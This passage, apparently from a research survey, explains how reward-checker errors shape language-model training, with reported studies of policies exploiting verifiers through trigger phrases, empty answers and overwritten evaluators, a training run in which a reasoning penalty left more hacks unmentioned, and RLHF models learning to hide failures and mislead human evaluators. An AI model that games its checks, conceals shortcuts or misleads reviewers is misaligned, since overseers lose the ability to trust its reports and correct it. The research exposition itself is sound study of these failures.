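If random errors affected only speed, every run with a positive J would eventually reach the clean score. This rarely happens in experiments, mainly because training stops first. Rad and colleagues stopped every run after 1,410 steps. Accuracy had risen throughout the runs with positive J, and they don't claim to know where those runs would have ended. For a developer with a fixed budget, slower learning means a lower final score.

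A second reason is the penalty on drift from the reference model, usually called a KL penalty. It pulls the policy back towards its starting point while the reward pulls it away, and training settles where the two balance. A weaker reward signal means a balance closer to the start. Rad and colleagues derive such a balance point themselves, so their slogan applies to training without the penalty. In El Mansouri and colleagues' version, the final success rate s satisfies

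$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde{\sigma}}\right)$$

where s₀ is the reference model's success rate, β is the strength of the penalty and σ̃ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards at the balance point. Suppose s₀ is 20% and β is 1. Clean training settles at about 68%. If a quarter of all rewards are flipped, so that J is 0.5, it settles at about 41%, and further training doesn't help.

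The gap depends heavily on the penalty's strength. With β at 0.2, both runs in this example settle above 98%. A weak penalty alone therefore seems unlikely to explain El Mansouri and colleagues' largest losses, at least under their own formula. Gupta and Joshi point out that those experiments also had a fixed budget and no clipping, GRPO's usual limit on large changes. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy score by about 6 points.

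### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the two error rates, there is a simple way to undo their average effect. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward r̃ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - a}{J}$$

For the MATH-500 model verifier, an accepted answer would count as 1.32 and a rejected one as −0.67. The verifier accepts right answers 83.8% of the time and wrong ones 33.6% of the time, so right answers would average 1 and wrong ones 0.

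Standard GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use a GRPO variant that omits the division or divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation. Without the division, the correction amounts to dividing every advantage by J. This restores the signal's strength relative to the KL penalty, but it enlarges the random fluctuations by the same factor and can't show which rewards were mistaken.

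In the experiments with artificial noise, the correction usually recovered part of the loss. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, scored 74.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after clean training. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, it scored 62.2% without the correction and 68.3% with it. Llama-3.2-1B, under milder noise, did better with corrected noisy rewards (71.0%) than with clean ones (65.7%). El Mansouri and colleagues think the correction may act as regularisation. Alternatively, larger updates may simply have suited this model, in which case some of the benefit has little to do with errors.

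With real reward models, the correction improved results by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. The researchers estimated the error rates from a labelled fifth of the dataset, creating wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones or putting bugs into correct code. A policy's own mistakes may be more convincing, so the true false-positive rate could well be higher than the estimate.

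Gupta and Joshi also describe a correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false-negative rate. It estimates that rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of a rule checker's rejections. The correction raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. It also avoids dividing by J, a step that makes the full correction very noisy when J is small.

### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

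Both corrections assume that errors are random. Zhu and Kang tested non-random errors by replacing reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when it affected 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when it affected all of them. The correction that uses only the false-negative rate failed even when the researchers supplied the true rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

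Working out J for a single question shows why. Suppose the label is a random wrong answer that the model never gives. The checker rejects everything, so J is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the label is instead the model's most common mistake, which makes up 40% of its wrong answers, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. J is then 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4, and training on that question teaches the mistake. If most other labels are sound, J for the whole dataset is still positive, and dividing by it strengthens the training toward this mistake as well as the training toward right answers.

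This largely reconciles two titles that seem to contradict each other, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive*. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors at random on every pass, whereas Zhu and Kang's errors stayed on the same questions and matched answers the model already tended to give. Errors from an outdated answer key, or from a misconception common among the people who wrote it, would be closer to the second case. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger across many questions are worse still, and the next section covers them.

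### When random rewards seem to work

Training on rewards with J = 0 can raise a model's benchmark score even though such rewards carry no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi recount that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model.

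Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. Random upward and downward updates would normally cancel out, but clipping limits some more than others, so the net effect strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in code, which helps it solve mathematics problems, so strengthening this habit raises its score.

Other researchers suspect contamination, meaning the model had seen the benchmark before the experiment. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training on random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall answers it had already memorised.

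*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the effect depends on how strong the model is. It finds that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and it reports gains on models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's training data can't explain. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are also partly compatible, since training could bring out both memorised answers and useful habits in the same model.

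The dispute matters for the noise experiments because many of them used Qwen models and old mathematics benchmarks. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Its MATH-500 score peaked at 70.2%, barely below the 72.0% it reached when trained with 40% of rewards flipped. The model had started at about 5%, so low that part of the gain may have come from learning to present its answers in the format the grader expected. A high score on such a benchmark after noisy training is therefore weak evidence that the noisy rewards taught the model to solve problems.

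Random rewards don't reliably help Qwen models either. When Lv and colleagues flipped 50% of the rewards, training on the same model broke down. Rad and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on Python problems when its rewards were random (J = 0).

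## How training finds and exploits a checker's consistent errors

Unlike the random errors in the previous section, a checker's consistent errors can become more common during training, because the policy learns to produce the outputs that trigger them. The policy can thus become adversarial to its own verifier even when no person is trying to fool it.

Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, and they note that the error rates in their equation may drift as the policy changes.

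### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of the coding assistant's outputs end with a confident sentence saying that every edge case has been handled, and the model judge always gives these outputs a 1. It scores all other outputs correctly. Half of the assistant's work is right, with or without the sentence, so the other outputs average 0.5. To isolate the effect, assume the assistant never gets better at coding. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of output by its average score, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

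The sentence scores twice as well as the alternative, so its odds double each round. If x is its share after n rounds,

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{1}{99} \times 2^n$$

At the start, the judge is wrong about only 0.5% of outputs, and random errors at that rate would weaken the signal by about 1%. But the same judge accepts 39% of wrong outputs after six rounds of training, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. Over the ten rounds, the average score rises from about 0.51 to 0.96, while the share of code that works stays at half.

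The outcome is worse if the model tends to skip work when it includes the sentence. If outputs that contain the sentence are always wrong, the share of working code falls from 49.5% to about 4% in ten rounds.

How fast the sentence spreads depends on how well the other outputs score. It would need 44 rounds to reach half of all outputs if the others averaged 0.9, but only two if they averaged 0.1. Exploits should therefore spread fastest on hard tasks, where honest work seldom earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that, in experiments where models could overwrite the program that scored them, this hacking succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. The round counts are only illustrative, because real algorithms don't multiply shares by scores so neatly.

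Researchers already knew the general problem from RLHF, where a policy trained for long enough against a learned reward model gets worse by the true standard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Gupta and Joshi think the new element in RLVR is that developers often treat the checker as exact.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied consistent errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the right answer, they could track the true reward alongside the observed one. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO that samples four answers per question.

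The table shows how often each trained model was right on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

| Error built into the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
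| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Consistent false negatives did little lasting harm, because the policy could stop writing in the form that the checker rejected. This worked even in an extreme test where the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. If a checker rejected every answer on some subject, changing the form wouldn't help, and the policy would learn nothing about that subject.

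Consistent false positives were much more harmful. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. From then on, nearly every answer got a reward of 1, so the four answers to each question usually had the same reward and zero advantage, and learning stalled. The policy had still learned something, since a nearly right answer usually requires mostly right arithmetic.

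A plateau also leaves much of the model's ability intact. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" error solved 90.0% of problems at least once, close to the 91.0% after clean training. The model trained with the "python" error solved only 4.0%. However, some of the rise to 64.3% at the plateau may reflect more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic, because untrained Qwen scored 53.3% when sampled at a lower temperature, which makes answers less random.

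### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

Both words guaranteed a reward, but the policy learned a different way of answering with each. It typically opened with "Certainly" and then did the sum properly, whereas with "python" it wrote something resembling a program and made up its output. In Egashira and colleagues' example, the policy gives −33.0534 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

To measure this difference, they define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t as

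$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A*(y) is the advantage output y would get from a perfect checker. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger are right more often than the policy's other answers to the same questions, and negative if less often.

They then ran 51 further experiments with OLMo, each rewarding a different three-word phrase that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's outputs. These four show the pattern:

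| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common and led to a plateau. "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it disappeared during training without visible damage.

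The toy example can't explain that last result, because in it a phrase that always earns a reward should spread from any starting share. A likely reason is that training a neural network on right answers also weakens patterns that tend to accompany wrong ones, so a rare phrase can vanish before it has earned many rewards. Even the rare phrase here started in about one output in 17, and these runs don't show what happens to much rarer triggers.

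The error also has to be consistent. When the checker accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% it was close to ideal. This makes sense, since a trick that works half the time is worse than answering honestly once honest answers succeed more often.

The effect of a checker's error also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. The near-miss error, which only caused a plateau in the base models, made this model collapse at almost every tolerance tried. It could probably produce near misses from the start, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

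The main patterns held across three random seeds and in the larger OLMo3-32B. All of this evidence comes from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers designed. Computing conditional advantage also requires the true rewards, which developers usually lack.

### Judges that came to accept empty answers

Similar collapses have happened with errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that tended to reward stock openings, 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:". In *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026), a policy trained on mathematics problems against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs. Most of the collapsed policies converged on empty outputs within about 170 steps. An empty answer is similar to the "python" trigger but worse, because it can never be correct.

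Checkers that use fixed rules can have the same problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles in which a model was meant to infer a general rule from examples. The checker tested only whether the model labelled the examples correctly, so the model could pass by listing the labels without inferring the rule. From about step 250 of training, the observed reward and the true reward diverged.

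But many consistent errors never turn into exploits. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied a policy trained on basic Python problems with incomplete tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Perhaps each set of tests had a different gap, so no single trick worked across many problems. By contrast, a judge that gives higher scores to a particular opening has the same gap on every question.

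Earlier training can also trigger hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), six models first learned from another model's worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Of eight models without this preparation, two also learned to hack, but their true reward only plateaued. The samples are too small to show whether the preparation made hacking more likely, but it seems to have made the effect on true reward worse.

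Mahmoud and colleagues studied a less dramatic case, the medical and science training described earlier. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the judge's new credit for rubric criteria all three reference models rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. The medical result was similar for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

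Part of this increase could occur without the policy exploiting the judge. Once a policy has made the easy genuine improvements, mistakes form a larger share of any new credit, even if the judge's error rate doesn't change. But the policy trained with the weaker judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the judge's scores kept rising. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score improved until the end of training.

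### Why accuracy measured before training misleads

An error rate describes a verifier together with the outputs it happens to score. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces output y, and let V(y) be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. The false-positive rate is then

$$a = \frac{\sum_{y\,\text{wrong}} \pi(y)\,V(y)}{\sum_{y\,\text{wrong}} \pi(y)}$$

Training changes π, so a can rise even though V stays the same. In the toy example, it rose from 1% to 91%. Youden's J changes with a, so a J that is safely positive at the start may not stay positive as training continues.

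A checker with a lower initial error rate can even produce a worse model. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues restricted the near misses their checker accepted to only overestimates or only underestimates. The restricted checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start than the original, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because the right answer was no longer in the middle of the range the checker rewarded, so training pulled the policy away from it.

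Audits can also miss rare triggers. If one output in 10,000 contains a trigger, an audit of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing none. A training run like Egashira and colleagues', which scores 128,000 outputs, would include about 13 with the trigger even if training never made it more common.

A checker's accuracy on a fixed test set gives some indication of how well it will work in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. But xVerify, a trained verifier far more accurate than math-verify on fixed answers, improved the resulting policy by only 0.8 points. Another reward model had withstood deliberate attacks on its scores but was still hacked during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of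 training.

That requires a trusted judge, which may be too expensive to run often. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the rubric. A shrinking gap suggests that the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference models' scores peaked. Under the weaker judge, the training reward gave no such warning and kept rising until the end of training or close to it. Because the measure relies on the rubric as its standard, it can't detect whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

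### When the model's own majority vote is the reward

When there is no answer key, developers can use majority voting. The model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with training on the true answers, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and a large set of mathematics problems. Majority voting at first did as well or better on three competition benchmarks, but accuracy on them later fell while the observed reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

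The mechanism is close to the toy example. If p is the share of answers that agree with the majority and β is the strength of the KL penalty, He and colleagues show that an update carried all the way to its optimum would give a new share p′ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each real update goes only part of the way, but always in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same, its share approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong.

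Most of the rewards can be correct at first even when the majority answer is wrong. In the study that introduced this method, 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time, gives one popular wrong answer 10% of the time, and spreads the other 85% of its outputs over many different wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the popular answer and wrongly rejects the right one, but it correctly rejects everything else, so 85% of the rewards are correct. Once training has raised the popular answer's share to 90%, at least 90% of the rewards are wrong.

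He et al. also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confident answers. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of its original answer, whether it was right or wrong. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because each additional word lowers the total, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Tuning the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable majority-vote run collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

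Voting can still help when a model trains briefly on a small set of problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although that model may have seen the competition's problems. They also cite a study in which models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The average can stay flat or rise despite these losses because the models become more reliable on problems they already tend to get right.

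### A penalty on admitted shortcuts

Penalties can have consistent errors too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A penalty like this catches only the shortcuts that the model mentions, so the model can avoid it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

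*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the same hacks, hacks that the model didn't mention in its written reasoning became about four times as common, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the run by that reasoning would have seen hacking decline.

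In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty suppressed those mentions in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which might have happened anyway as training went on. The analysis also covers only one small run that wasn't part of any production model. Google still treats the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, since developers lose evidence about shortcuts if the model learns not to mention them.

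### Hardening the checker

One way to fix a judge is to train it to reject the outputs that fool it. Gupta and Joshi report that *AdvJudge-Zero* did this with short strings that had flipped its judge's verdicts. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judge prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But a new search found other strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies in these runs hadn't found those strings, but a longer run or a different policy might. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on truncated responses labelled as wrong, which cut its false positives on known trick strings to 0.1%, but they tested it only on fixed outputs, without a policy training against it.

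A structural check instead changes what an output must do to earn the reward. For the logic puzzles, Helff and colleagues used a checker that also tests the answer on an equivalent version of the puzzle, where a general rule still works but a list of memorised labels fails. With this checker, the gap between observed and true reward stayed near zero. Another option is to use the weaker judge less often. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) examined a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. Using it as the main reward cut a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71.11% to 31.16%. Using it only on questions where every answer had failed the ordinary check avoided the hacking. Both solutions require a known loophole or a better check, and a request like the museum exhibition has neither.

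Developers can also act on the policy's internal activations. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found a pattern of activity associated with shortcuts and gave less credit to outputs that showed it strongly. For Phi-4-mini, a small model that could overwrite its own evaluator, this lowered the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. But the model solved only 12.0% of the programming problems, up from 1.2%.

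Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. A stronger judge may make the remaining exploits harder to notice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), policies hacked simpler judges of every size. Policies trained against judges that reason before judging produced outputs that also fooled the separate, more trusted judge used to evaluate them. One of these policies reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

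## What changes when a person vouches for work they cannot fully check

A person who approves a piece of work has often seen much less of it than the judges in the previous section, who could read every word of the output they scored. When users of the coding assistant click "approve" at the end of a session, they may have read the assistant's summary and tried the new feature once, without opening most of the files it changed. The click records what they believe about the work, so training rewards whatever produced that belief, even if every user is honest and does their best.

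### An error message that nobody sees

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out the consequences for RLHF with a simple example. An AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The person judging the agent sees only a log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, attempt the CUDA installation with normal logging, or attempt it with a command that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way. But if the installation fails and the agent has discarded the errors, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the driver.

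A task's *return* is its total reward. Here the driver is worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. Suppose hiding a failure subtracts one more, because the person would rather know about it. An openly reported failure then has a return of −4 and a hidden one −5. Let h be the probability, in the person's mind, that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure. The person values such a log at

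$$h \times (-5) + (1-h) \times 1 = 1 - 6h$$

This is better than the −4 for an openly reported failure if h is below 5/6. Training therefore favours hiding failures over reporting them unless the person is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

The table gives the average returns in two cases, calculated from Lang and colleagues' formulas.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Person's suspicion of a silent log (h) | Agent's choice after the driver | True return | Return as judged |
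|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | Install, normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Install, discard errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Stop | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Install, normal logging | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Install, discard errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should install CUDA with normal logging, but RLHF trains it to discard the errors. In the second, the installation is nearly hopeless and the agent should stop. But a suspicious person would think the short log hid a failure, so the agent attempts the installation to show that it has nothing to hide. Changing the person's level of suspicion wouldn't help here, because if the chance of success is below a third but not zero, RLHF never trains the agent to stop, whatever h is.

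### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error in the person's judgement. Let G be the true return and G_obs the return the person expects, averaged over everything they think could have happened given what they saw. The overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it causes more overestimation on average than the best policy and looks better to the person. Discarding errors in the first case above is an example, with an average overestimation of 1.5 compared with none for honest logging. A policy shows *overjustification* if it causes less underestimation on average than the best policy but has a lower true return. The hopeless attempt in the second case is an example, because it removes an underestimation of 5.4 but lowers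 the true return from 1 to −2.5.

Their main theorem compares a policy that is optimal under ordinary RLHF, but not in truth, with one that is truly optimal but that RLHF would not choose. If what happened fully determines what the person sees, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. Averaged over a policy's behaviour,

$$\bar{G}_{\text{obs}} = \bar{G} + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

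The RLHF policy looks better than the truly optimal one although its true return is lower. Overestimation minus underestimation must therefore be larger for the RLHF policy, which means it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. This argument doesn't require the policy to intend to deceive anyone. The theorem assumes a fairly capable person, who can work out the expected return from their beliefs and usually prefers the better option.

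More trust doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent should install a software library, and a successful installation normally leaves no message in the log. The agent learns to skip the installation if the person tends to read silence as success, and to print a long report the person would prefer not to see if the person is sceptical. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long report, the agent switches between these behaviours when the person thinks silence means success 30% of the time. RLHF doesn't choose the quiet installation, which is what the person wants, at any level of trust.

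Developers could try to correct for this by modelling what the person sees and believes. This correction found the best policy in three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the first case in the table. A successful CUDA installation there produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so the person's choices reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. A reward function can fit every choice while putting a very high value on success with errors discarded and a low value on success with normal logging. Training on that function would teach the agent to hide errors. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to estimate people's beliefs, which differ from one person to the next.

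### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

These examples show what training would favour, but not how often real people are misled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they describe as the first systematic study of the question under a standard RLHF pipeline. In one task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve algorithm problems. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could check people's verdicts against them.

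For the reading task, the researchers trained a policy against one of two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on this kind of argument, and the general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' responses. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

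They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody told the evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The false-positive rates below cover only the questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False-positive rate, before and after RLHF |
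|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. Evaluators judging the first reading policy were wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance when there are two possible answers.

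The evaluators tried at least as hard when checking the trained model's work as when checking the original model's. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds rather than 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests, whereas the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. On the reading task, the original model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, while the trained model stuck to its answer and invented more convincing evidence for it. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

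### How much of this was the experiment's fault

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found from the code that the policy in the reading task rarely had enough information to answer correctly. The code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the shortened stories. The reward models saw none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. In a rerun of the original setup, the policies learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

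Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut text from the story again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it probably doesn't explain all of the original result.

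According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, since people can't read a long document to check every answer. That fairly describes many attesters, but an ordinary developer would at least give the policy the document. The reading results are best seen as evidence about training in which neither the policy nor its judge can find the truth, an extreme version of Lang and colleagues' problem. They are much weaker evidence about RLHF in which the policy could get approval by being right.

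The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has repeated the experiment with its problems fixed. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, and a 384-token limit on answers may have encouraged dense code that is hard to review. Only ten people evaluated the programs, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The training reward also only approximated human approval, though fairly closely.

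Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or the training with the other two rewards. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products that optimised users' feedback. They dispute how strong that incentive is when developers train on paid annotators' preferences.

### What unreliable comparisons are good for

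If raters can't judge the work reliably, their choices might still be useful in some other way. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) simulated unreliable people with small language models. The small models wrote example answers and compared pairs of answers, and larger models learned from both. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

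Copying the examples worked fairly well, and the larger models became more accurate than the small ones that had taught them. The models were then trained on the comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. This added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on drifting away from the starting model. A weak penalty let the model learn the supervisor's mistakes, while a strong one kept it from unlearning the errors it had copied from the examples. When the comparisons were always correct, a weak penalty worked best and DPO clearly helped.

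They got better results by using the comparisons to repair the examples. They split the examples in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model answer the questions in the other half. The supervisor compared each new answer with the existing one, and the preferred answer went into the dataset. At most 15% of the examples changed in each round. They then trained a fresh model on the revised set. This method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. Replacing examples without the comparisons made the models worse.

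One likely reason is that a mistaken comparison does less damage here. It leaves one bad example in the dataset, while preference training pushes the model further towards whatever the supervisor wrongly prefers. The same mistaken preference, repeated across many examples, could still build up over several rounds. Even the better method fell well short of a model trained on correct examples.

Ye and colleagues also tested the idea with people, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method), described an unmapped forest. Another worker replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Repairing the examples again worked better than DPO, though DPO helped a little at first, much as it had when the simulated comparisons were reliable. The researchers conclude that comparing these answers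 was still fairly easy for people even with little time. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with work that people struggle to judge.

### Approving a label that a model suggested

Developers often try to save effort by having a model propose a verdict and a person confirm it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this arrangement in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The annotators labelled quotations from community conversations, for example by marking the reasons someone gave for getting vaccinated. Some worked unaided, while others saw a language model's suggestions, either as text beside the quotation or as labels already highlighted.

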